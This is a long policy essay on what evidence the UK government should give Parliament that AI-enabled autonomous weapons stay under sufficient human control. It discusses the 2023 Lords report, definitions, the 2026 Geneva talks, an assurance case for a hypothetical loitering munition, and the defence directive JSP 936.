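# Demonstrating to a parliament that AI-enabled weapons are under sufficient human control: the evidence a government should provide

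## What legislators have asked governments to demonstrate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once it is activated. Warships have carried narrow versions for decades, chiefly guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and artificial intelligence (AI) now lets engineers build weapons that search for vehicles or people on land. In December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, ended a year-long inquiry into these weapons with a report titled *Proceed with Caution*. The committee wrote in paragraph 182 that the government must demonstrate that the AI-enabled autonomous weapons Britain develops or deploys will work under "sufficient levels of human control to be compliant with IHL on the battlefield". IHL is international humanitarian law, the laws of war. Human control means people's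 ability to decide, limit, foresee and stop what a weapon does, and to answer for it.

In paragraph 183, the committee also demanded that the government demonstrate to Parliament that it has an effective system of weapons reviews, the legal checks on new weapons that states must carry out under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The committee wanted that system to handle weapons that keep learning after deployment, and it wanted thresholds for triggering a new review. It made this demand because witnesses had raised serious doubts about whether armed forces could use AI in targeting and still obey the law (paragraph 181).

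Paragraph 183 concerns institutional procedures, and a ministry could meet much of it with documents, whereas paragraph 182 concerns how weapons will behave when people use them.

In February 2024 the UK Government replied to both at once in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It said it "wholly agrees" that the weapons it deploys must be used lawfully, then listed its controls. Policy frameworks, risk management, testing and operator training apply before use. During use, commanders follow targeting procedures, set the system's limits and monitor its performance. Reports, investigations and software updates follow afterwards. The Government said a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon, but did not say how large a change counts as material. It promised to make every effort to be transparent with Parliament and the public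 "about our governance ...".

The committee used the word "demonstrate", but the government agreed to a sentence that left it out. The reply contains no test result, error rate or review finding for any weapon. The one field exercise it names, Spring Storm in Estonia in 2021, involved planning software, and the government gave no results from it. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Proceed in Harmony*, called the reply "a public relations document" that restated existing plans. That is too harsh on some points, since the ministry accepted that it must assess people and software as a team and retest when the setting changes. The ministry had also briefed the committee in private, so members may have seen more than the public did. But the published reply does not give enough information to check any particular weapon against paragraph 182.

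### Describing a process and demonstrating a result

A hypothetical weapon, called here the example munition, illustrates the gap. It is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target. A commander gives it a fixed area and time, and within those limits it attacks armoured vehicles that its onboard software recognises.

A government could truthfully say that lawyers reviewed this munition, engineers tested it, operators passed a course and commanders must set the search area. Suppose that, in trials over roads with mixed traffic, one version of the munition strikes one civilian lorry for every 200 armoured vehicles, and another strikes one for every ten. The government's description would be true of both versions, and only the trial counts would distinguish them.

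The 2024 reply states only that the controls exist. For each control on the government's list, a legislator also needs to know whether anyone applied it to this weapon, what they found, and what standard they judged the finding against.

Trial results hold only for the conditions of the trial, and the committee accepted in paragraph 90 of its report that testing against every possible scenario may be impossible. "Demonstrate" therefore has to mean something like providing enough evidence about a particular weapon in a particular use that an outsider could use it to disagree with the conclusion, rather than proving the conclusion beyond doubt.

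### How software recognises a target

The recognition software in such a weapon is typically an image classifier, a program that scores a picture against each category on a fixed list. Engineers gather thousands of pictures and label each one, for example as an armoured vehicle or a lorry. The program contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a procedure runs each picture through the program, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the program scores most of the training pictures correctly, and engineers usually freeze the weights before anyone uses it.

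In flight, the camera supplies a new picture, and the scores might be 0.93 for armoured vehicle, 0.05 for lorry and 0.02 for anything else. If the designers have set a threshold of 0.90, the munition treats the object as a target. With a higher threshold, it would attack fewer lorries by mistake but fail to recognise more tanks. Somebody has to choose the threshold, so this is one of the points at which people exercise control long before a launch.

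A score of 0.93 means that the pixels resemble what the engineers labelled as armoured vehicles, not that there is a 93 per cent chance the object is one or that an attack would be lawful. The resemblance also depends on the training pictures. In September 2023 Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the software may do badly in desert, jungle or snow if most of the available tank pictures have a dark-green European background (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). His remedy was synthetic data, artificial pictures that show the tank in other landscapes and under other camouflage. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, objected that the people and programs that make these pictures add their own biases. Copinger-Symes agreed that bias could not be eliminated, and said the ministry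 could control only for the biases it knew about.

### What the law asks of an attacker

Three rules of IHL matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, so the example munition may hit an enemy tank but not the school bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, so a lone tank parked beside a crowded market may be off limits even though it is a military objective. Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians. For example, a commander who learns that a refugee column is crossing the search area delays the launch until the column has left.

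A classifier helps with only a small part of the first rule, as an example from the Lords debate on the report in April 2024 shows (Hansard, 2024). Earl Attlee described a drone that detects an enemy armoured battalion group. The vehicles are packed together in the open, without camouflage, and the crews are sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that morning's intelligence summary, which hinted that the enemy's cohesion was failing, would see a unit that had given up. The law protects soldiers who have surrendered, so the attack would be wrong even if the software identified every vehicle correctly.

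Proportionality is harder still, because it depends on a judgement made in advance. According to Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage*, an attack can remain lawful despite a disastrous outcome if the person deciding weighed the harm in good faith, using the information then available. With the example munition, the commander decides before anyone knows which vehicle it will strike, so the legal assessment depends mostly on what the commander could foresee about the area and the time. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, told the committee that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the difficulty is how people operate them. If so, certifying the hardware alone cannot meet paragraph 182, and the evidence has to cover both the weapon and how people intend to use it.

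### Software that only recommends

The same classifier could run on a headquarters computer, marking vehicles on a screen for an officer to approve. It would then be an AI decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the attack to a person. Paragraph 182, read literally, does not cover it, because the committee wrote about weapons.

There are good reasons to cover software that recommends targets, even though its errors pass through an officer first, while an error in a munition's software leads straight to a strike. The officer is a safeguard only if he or she has the time, the information and the willingness to say no. In the April debate, according to Hansard, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger cited reports that Israeli personnel using a system called Lavender in Gaza considered each target for about 20 seconds, and the Bishop of Newcastle spoke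 of a database of 37,000 potential targets. Both were repeating press reports, not findings. If both figures describe the same system, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, and it is hard to say what that approval would add.

Professor Noam Lubell, a lawyer at the University of Essex, told the committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that definitions keep referring to weapons, while some problems may start earlier in the targeting cycle, when a system identifies objects. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compares the two kinds of system on their reliability, how people interact with them and what each means for weapons reviews. If legislators demanded evidence only for weapons that attack unaided, a ministry could avoid the requirement by adding an approval button.

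Decision support was also nearer to use in Britain. Copinger-Symes told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in 2023 that the Ministry of Defence's own recognition systems were still mostly in research and development. But the armed forces had already used commercial tools to find safe areas and gatherings of civilians during that year's evacuation from Sudan.

### The dispute over a definition

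A legislator who wants evidence on each autonomous weapon first needs to know which weapons count as autonomous. Britain has no official definition. In *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee called this surprising and argued that without a definition the government could neither make meaningful policy nor take a full part in international talks. Other states and organisations had adopted flexible definitions that do not depend on any particular technology. The committee proposed two categories. "Fully" autonomous systems, once activated, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. "Partially" autonomous systems have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions, anywhere from identifying an object to engaging it.

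The ministry had told the inquiry that a narrow definition would soon be out of date and might hinder negotiations. In its reply, the UK Government argued more frankly that campaigners and some states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whatever fell inside it, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do in one part of its life, without regard to the controls around it. A ban might therefore cover a weapon that its owners had locked against all autonomous behaviour, because of its underlying potential.

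The objection about controls has some merit. If one of two identical munitions is locked so that an operator must approve each strike, the two are under quite different degrees of human control, yet a definition based on potential would put them in the same category. That is a reason to record the controls alongside the category, but hardly a reason to have no category. The treaty objection is coherent as diplomacy, but it fits awkwardly with the fact that Britain had already co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons with the United States and four other countries in March 2023. The definition in those articles, which the campaign group Article 36 (2023) reproduces, has almost the same wording as the committee's definition of "fully" autonomous systems.

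Ministers give an assurance that depends on the undefined term "fully autonomous". James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to have any. He gave the example of Phalanx, a naval gun that can detect and fire on incoming threats by itself once the crew has switched it on. Cartlidge said it was not fully autonomous because a commanding officer must judge that the situation warrants switching it on. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, added that people had programmed the scenarios in which it would fire. By his account, a weapon is fully autonomous if no human is accountable for it.

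Under the committee's test, Phalanx would count as fully autonomous, because once activated it selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator, though there is room to argue about whether shooting at a missile is "lethal force". The example munition would also be fully autonomous under the committee's test, but not under the ministry's, because a commander sets the area and the time. Hardly anything that an armed force would want to buy could count as fully autonomous under the ministry's test. An earlier British definition had a similar effect because it reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which Article 36's *Lords AI committee* described as science fiction.

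The assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons therefore rules out very little for a legislator, and no public list shows which systems paragraph 182 covers. Budgets do not help much, since the UK Government told the committee that it could not easily separate spending on AI from the larger programmes that contain it. According to Hansard, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, told the Lords in April 2024 that the ministry had some 250 AI projects under way or about to start, but he did not say how many involved weapons.

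Legislators can avoid this problem by asking which systems, in service or in development, identify, select or engage targets, and when a person can last stop them. Lubell recommended something similar when he urged common rules for all systems, whatever they are called. The ministry already has a suitable scale in its 2022 AI strategy, which the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee reproduced. The scale has five steps, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", where a system makes independent decisions within goals set by people. A table placing each system on that scale would give legislators a list to work from without committing the government to anything in a treaty negotiation.

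### Peers who feared too much caution

In the April 2024 debate, as recorded in Hansard, peers differed in how far they criticised the government's position. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, gave the reply "two cheers". He said the government had accepted the need for accountability to Parliament but made no apparent effort to show how it would work. Lord Mitchell, another member, called the reply tepid and in places wrong. Lord Browne compared the government's position on the definition to tailoring a suit for a man whose measurements are secret, and Lord Holmes of Richmond asked ministers to reopen the question. Attlee was content to leave the term undefined, because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments.

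Several peers worried more about delay. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister, said Britain would be at a serious disadvantage if its enemies adopted AI and it did not. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces and a member of the committee, asked the government not to let "undue caution" inhibit progress. He thought the armed forces of more civilised societies already regulate lethal force remarkably well. Lord Stevens of Birmingham wanted Parliament to encourage more risk-taking in trials and to spare officials "Gotcha" censure afterwards, and he urged the Royal Navy to move quickly. The Earl of Erroll thought parliamentary scrutiny would be too slow.

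Attlee raised the hardest case for anyone who wants a person to approve each attack. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators. He argued that a country fighting for survival, if its drones could complete an attack without an operator, would have to let them or lose. Lord Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself, because he had just explained why such a drone might attack a unit that had surrendered. Both points can be true. If jamming pushes armed forces towards weapons that nobody can call back, any remaining control has to come from decisions made before launch, and Parliament has had the least evidence about those decisions.

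The peers who complained about speed objected to Parliament using each bad trial result to attack the ministry, not to evidence as such. A ministry that expects such attacks has a reason to withhold its results. Erroll still wanted human control at the end of the process, and Houghton thought the pre-eminence of human agency was perhaps the most important element of the committee's findings. The committee had also asked the government to benchmark autonomous weapons against systems that people operate without AI, and the autonomous weapons might well perform better.

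Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked what new processes would keep humans accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous. Minto replied that the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, and that the ministry would publish its governance and reporting mechanisms that year.

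## What would count as sufficient human control

Almost any weapon would meet Minto's safeguard of human involvement throughout a system's life, because people design, buy and launch all weapons. Legislators need a more specific standard to judge the evidence about a particular weapon. Governments, the Red Cross and campaigners have proposed several, and a weapon can meet one and fail another.

With fixed limits, the example munition can show where they differ. A commander draws a 10 km by 10 km box on a map and launches one munition with one warhead. It searches the box for up to 30 minutes and attacks the first object that its software recognises as an armoured vehicle. If it finds none, it should disarm itself and crash. A radio link lets an operator watch the camera picture and call off an attack, but if an enemy jams the link, the munition continues without the operator.

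### The competing standards

The British standard comes from the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which promised "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry explained that this could mean a person supervising the system in real time, or people controlling it by setting its operating limits beforehand. Under that wording, the example munition could meet the standard even with its link jammed, because a commander chose the box and the half hour. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile needs a different kind of supervision from a munition searching for vehicles near a town. But nobody outside the ministry can apply the standard until the ministry writes down what the context requires for each weapon.

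The American standard is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive sets up an approval procedure for new weapons and requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American diplomats told other states in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgement does not mean manual control. A commander can exercise judgement in deciding when, where and why to launch. The munition could pass this test too, though "judgment" is a slightly stricter standard than "involvement". A person can be involved merely by being present, but evidence of judgement has to include what the commander knew and weighed.

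States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 they agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Drafts from their Group of Governmental Experts later used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). In January 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved the phrase to another part of the draft. Acheson reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show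 Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) that he moved it because the old part restated existing law, while the new one dealt with obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move implied that the phrase might add to existing law, and that became a point of dispute.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has mainly asked for limits on autonomous weapons and their use. It wants states to use them only against targets that are military by nature, to restrict how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, and to keep them away from places where civilians are present. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. The example munition meets the limit on targets reasonably well, but it breaks the limit on location when used over a road with civilian traffic, and nobody can supervise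 it when its link is jammed.

In *Increasing Complexity* (2023), the Dutch peace organisation PAX explains why such limits help. Older air-defence guns work close to their users and fire at simple targets, such as projectiles in the sky, so an operator can understand what might set the gun off and notice when the surroundings change. The example munition, by contrast, flies out of its user's sight and searches for targets that are much harder to recognise.

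Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits weapons that inherently operate without such control or that target people, and requires such control for all other weapons. The phrase alone is as vague as the British one, but Richard Moyes of Article 36 made it more specific in 2016. He asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the potential to intervene, and accountability. The munition with a jammed link would have difficulty meeting the requirement that a human be able to intervene.

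The sharpest disagreement is over what people must still be able to do after launch. The British and American wordings can be read as requiring nothing further if people set the limits well, while the ICRC and the campaigners want someone to be able to intervene. If a government shows Parliament its results before naming its standard, it can choose a standard those results already meet.

### What the Geneva group adopted in September 2026

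The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though in practice it did so in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock". The report is non-binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes, and contains a set of elements that a future instrument could use.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A United Nations transcript records the chair explaining before adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. A weapon still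 fits the description if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects to attack.

On that reading, the description covers the example munition, since "armoured vehicles" is a category. The answer is less clear if the commander sends it after one tank company that scouts have already found, because the text treats a "specific group of targets" differently. A campaigner from the Korean group PEACEMOMO, who attended the session, describes the dispute over those words in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted "group of specific targets" instead. They feared that a government could pass off a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, as a specific group, and so exclude the weapon from the description. The chair's reading addresses part of that fear, but the ICRC and the others did not get the wording they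 wanted.

Paragraph 25 weakens the British case against having a definition. In 2024 the government objected to wording based on what a system could do, yet in September 2026 Britain joined a consensus on a description of that kind, and its delegate "warmly" welcomed the report. The working description doesn't commit Britain to any law, but ministers can no longer easily claim that all such wording is unacceptable to them. Sari points out that the description may also cover more than states intended, since a sensor or an analysis program that could feed into an attack might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. It would then cover some of the decision-support software that paragraph 182 of the Lords report leaves out.

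In a transcript of the United Nations' preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch summarised the result on control a week later, saying that states need control and human judgement to comply with the law of armed conflict, and that the text specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may do so directly or indirectly, which leaves room for limits that a commander sets before launch.

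Drafts had put judgement ahead of control. According to OhmyNews, the United States wanted to reverse the order, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, and the final text has "control and human judgement". Egypt's delegate objected that a state might then claim to comply by fitting a machine with a safety device. After pushing for days, Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence that partly meets the objection. Under it, however a state exercises control, people must use their own judgement to work out which measures the law requires, and must "implement such measures in practice". For the example munition, somebody would have to consider the size of the box, the length of the flight and what happens if civilians turn up.

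The 2026 text is less definite about testing, training and limits on use. In 2023 the same group agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should train operators. According to the chair, the 2026 text contains a broad range of measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. None of the delegates' summaries mentions a maximum area or duration, or an error rate.

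In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) transcript, Mexico's delegate asked on 2 September for tests under conditions as unpredictable as real combat. After the text was adopted, France listed what it still lacked, including the technical characteristics of tests, limits on a system altering its own mission parameters, and legal reviews of modified systems. The United States agreed that the group had run out of time to settle when states should review modifications. The Geneva talks therefore did not set the threshold for a new review that the Lords committee had requested.

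According to Acheson, observers complained in January that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, when it should have required them. OhmyNews reports that South Korea regarded the risk-reducing measures as examples from which a state could choose. A ministry that has tested its weapon and trained its operators can fairly claim to be acting in the spirit of the text, but it cannot use the text to show that the tests were hard enough.

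The draft also lost a good deal of text in the last days of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes that cut references to design and development, ethics, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair himself removed a paragraph that would have stopped states from making, buying, stockpiling or passing on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he says he did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", and "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

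For anyone collecting evidence, the four deleted properties are the most serious loss. Engineers can test whether a weapon behaves predictably and reliably, and investigators cannot reconstruct a strike that left no trace. Predictability is arguably still implied, since nobody can understand the anticipated effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably, but a government could dispute that implication more easily than an explicit mention of predictability.

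### Turkey's reservation and the November mandate

Hours before the adoption, Turkey put its own understanding of the text on record, in the same United Nations transcript that contains the chair's reading. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey takes "must" in the text to restate each state's existing obligations, which matters to Turkey because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. Turkey also said that the text does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

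This is one state's interpretation, and other states need not adopt it. Even if it is right, it does not reduce what British legislators can ask for, because Britain has joined the protocol and is already bound by its detailed rules on precautions and weapons reviews. The request in paragraph 182 is only for evidence of compliance with existing IHL.

The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November 2026, had to decide the next step. Before it opened, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

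The parties agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reported. A binding protocol remains possible. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations rejected the verb "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop". An agreed international standard is therefore unlikely before late 2028. Legislators who want to judge a weapon sooner will have to choose a standard themselves or make their government state one.

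### Weapons that no evidence could justify

The ICRC disagrees with the assumption made so far, that good enough evidence could in principle justify the use of any weapon. Anews reported that after the November conference, the ICRC urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

The argument for banning unpredictable weapons is close to a matter of logic, because testers try a weapon in some situations and infer how it will behave in others. If the example munition kept adjusting its own weights in flight, the software that chose a target in minute 25 would differ from the software that had been tested, and a thousand successful trials would be poor grounds for trusting the next flight. Establishing that a given weapon is unpredictable also takes evidence, though. Such a ban would put the burden on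 the government, which would have to show that the weapon behaves predictably before any of its other results counted.

The case against targeting people combines two arguments that call for different responses from a legislator. The practical argument is that a soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a camera image often cannot show whether either has happened. OhmyNews gives the example of a profile for people in khaki shirts with backpacks and long objects, which would also fit a farmer carrying tools. Better sensors and harder tests could weaken this argument.

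The other argument is moral. The Holy See's delegate in Geneva cited Pope Leo XIV's view that no machine's calculation can replace moral judgement, and Human Rights Watch writes of "digital dehumanization". If it is wrong in itself for a machine to pick out a person to kill, no error rate can make it right. A legislator who accepts this argument can reject an anti-personnel weapon without reading the test results, but one who accepts only the practical argument has to read them. The September text does not explicitly ban such weapons.

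The example munition falls on the permitted side of the ICRC's line because it attacks vehicles, although it will usually kill the people inside them. The line makes good practical sense, since a tank is, with some exceptions, a military objective whoever drives it, but it is harder to defend morally. If being selected by a machine offends a soldier's dignity, it is not obvious why being inside an armoured vehicle should change that.

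Several governments reply that existing law already forbids unlawful use. Russia told the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for more prohibitions, and that each state should decide its own form of control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The reply has some force, because using a weapon that strikes indiscriminately is already illegal. A ban on unpredictable weapons would either repeat that rule or catch weapons that some commander could have used lawfully, perhaps in an empty stretch of sea. But a rule against unlawful attacks does not provide a way to find out in advance whether a weapon will lead to them, which is what the Lords committee wanted to know.

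These governments can also point out that commanders have always exercised control before launch, since no gunner can call back a shell. I find this partly persuasive, but a shell lands close to where somebody aimed it, usually within a minute or two. The example munition selects its target up to half an hour after launch, anywhere within 100 square kilometres. Control before launch may well be enough for it, but the commander has to foresee much more than with a shell.

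### An assurance case for the example munition

None of these standards is a checklist. Engineers who have to show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe often write an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The large claim here is that a commander can use the example munition, within its stated limits, under enough human control to comply with IHL. Four smaller claims can support it.

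| Claim | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The munition's effects are bounded and foreseeable | Trial flights with jamming and mixed traffic, with results for each type of vehicle | Munitions still armed outside the box or after minute 30; a type of civilian vehicle that the software repeatedly takes for a tank |
| The commander understands its limits | Commanders' predictions set against what the munition then did | Commanders who predict wrongly, or who launch over terrain that nobody tested |
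| Someone has the time and means to stop it, or the commander has lawfully done without | Timed trials of the abort order; written reasons for each launch without a link | Abort orders that arrive after impact; reasons that rest on facts nobody checked |
| A named person answers for the result | Launch records and a clear chain of authority | A staged wrong strike after which investigators cannot establish who decided what |

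The last column matters most because an assurance case is easy to write badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the outset that the aircraft was safe. If a ministry writes down, before the trials begin, what would prove it wrong, it has less chance to explain away a bad result.

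The claim about effects is harder to meet than it looks, because the box limits where the munition may fly but doesn't keep civilians out. During a half-hour flight, a lorry driving at 40 km/h can cover 20 km, so any lorry within 20 km of the box at launch could be inside it before the flight ends. To know what the munition might encounter, the commander needs to know the traffic across about 2,160 square kilometres, more than twenty times the area of the box. If the flight lasts only ten minutes, that area shrinks to about 500 square kilometres. A government therefore needs to report both the size of the box and the length of the flight, because the limit depends on both.

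A weapon limited to armoured vehicles could still attack unlawful targets. Some armies carry their wounded in armoured ambulances, which the law protects, and police forces, peacekeepers and banks use armoured vehicles too. The ministry would have to show either that the software can distinguish these vehicles from lawful targets or that commanders launch the weapon only where none of them are likely to be.

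On 3 September the chair changed the paragraph on understanding in the Geneva drafts. He thought understanding was "difficult to ensure", so he asked instead that the weapon's use "can be understood". A well-written manual might meet that wording. The claim in the assurance case is that the commander who actually launches the weapon understands its use. Trainers can test this by showing commanders a map with known traffic, asking what the munition would attack, and then running the trial.

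While the communications link works, an operator's ability to stop the munition depends on having enough time. If the munition sends an image of its chosen target 12 seconds before impact, the image takes two seconds to arrive, and an abort order takes one second to work, the operator has nine seconds to check the target and decide whether to abort. Only trials with real operators can show whether that is enough.

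Whether a commander may use a weapon without a link is a legal question. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, and must cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The article does not expressly require a weapon that its user can recall, so launching one without a link may be lawful, provided that the commander considered the whole flight when deciding to launch. The written reasons should give the age of the intelligence and explain why a shorter flight or a smaller area would not have been enough. An investigator could refute them by finding, for example, that pictures of the roads described as current were four hours old.

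Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva group in March that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. That is a good reason to treat the fourth claim as more than paperwork. A person's name on a launch form proves little if that person had no authority to refuse the launch or had never seen the trial results.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions that can be used to check whether four claims are enough. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under "tracing", an outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system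 can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds may contribute very little to tracking, because he has no time to notice a reason to refuse. The conditions are a philosophical proposal that no court applies, but they reveal two gaps in the list.

Tracing requires that a person who answers for the result also understands the munition, so the ministry should not be able to prove these two claims separately. Suppose the engineer who chose the recognition threshold understands the munition perfectly but isn't accountable for any launch, and the officer who signed the launch form is fully accountable but doesn't know what a threshold is. Both claims are true, but tracing fails because they are true of different people. The ministry should have to show that the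 person who answers for a launch also understood the munition, and should name someone who answers for the threshold as well.

Tracking exposes a bigger gap. Earl Attlee's armoured unit, which had given up the fight, could be inside the box while all four claims hold: the munition stays within its limits, the commander knows what the software can and cannot recognise, the written reasons for launching without a link are sound, and an officer has signed for the result. The munition would still kill people who have surrendered, because nothing in its software responds to surrender.

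The case therefore needs a fifth claim, about facts that would make an attack wrong but that the software cannot recognise. The ministry has to show either that someone who can still act on such facts will learn of them, or that commanders have good grounds to think they will not arise within the box during the half hour. An exercise could refute this claim if the crews of a tank company put out white flags ten minutes into a flight, a scout reported it by radio, and nobody who could stop the munition heard of it before it struck.

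## Written policies and approval rules

A ministry that had to support these five claims would probably start with its policies, because it has already written them and can publish most. A policy shows which duties exist and which officials hold them, but it doesn't show that anyone carried them out for a particular weapon. Britain has a directive on all military AI, while the United States has a rule specifically for weapons, with its own approval procedure.

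### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Minto told the Lords in April 2024 that the ministry would publish its governance mechanisms that year. By May it had issued the directive, Joint Service Publication 936, internally, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). In November the ministry released the public part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which applies to every defence project that includes AI, from logistics software to weapons. In it, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice.

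The cover note asks each defence organisation to list the AI it uses, develops or plans, and to write a plan for applying the directive. Each organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who helps assign roles and checks that training is adequate. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems. Further chapters of the directive cover every stage of a system's life, including data collection, testing and later modification. For the example munition, the most useful document produced under the directive would be the completed risk assessment, with the risks the team recorded and the name of the person who accepted them.

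The cover note also calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Under the note, a team that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is a sensible way to introduce a large new policy, but it means that a project can follow the note while missing some compulsory requirements. A minister can therefore tell Parliament that JSP 936 applies to the munition without saying that the munition complies with it. Legislators should ask which requirements the project does not yet meet and when it will meet each one. The ministry also promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

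The ministry declines to publish a list of compliant systems. It considers such a list impossible because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could deliver any given concept by following the directive. This reasoning is coherent, and the government also used it to argue against defining autonomous weapons. But it means that nobody can tell from the directive whether a given weapon is acceptable, since the ministry says this depends on choices that each project makes.

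One sentence in the cover note is more useful to legislators because it bases the ministry's policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. That is the campaigners' phrase, and Moyes's version of it includes timely human judgement and the potential to intervene. The cover note does not define the phrase, so legislators can reasonably ask whether the ministry means the same thing, and whether a munition with a jammed link would count as being under such control.

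Outsiders have had less access to the directive's method for assessing ethical risk, a toolkit in Part 2, than to its duties. *Supporting Resources*, a page for ministry project teams from a tool made with the defence laboratory Dstl, described Part 2 as unavailable to the general public in a copy from July 2025. Without the toolkit, readers who learn that a team assessed the munition's risks cannot judge whether the assessment was strict.

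Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, a UK Defence Journal article on the officers' first report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These appointments help support the claim that a named person answers for the result. They would help more if the ministry said how often these officers had delayed, changed or stopped a project.

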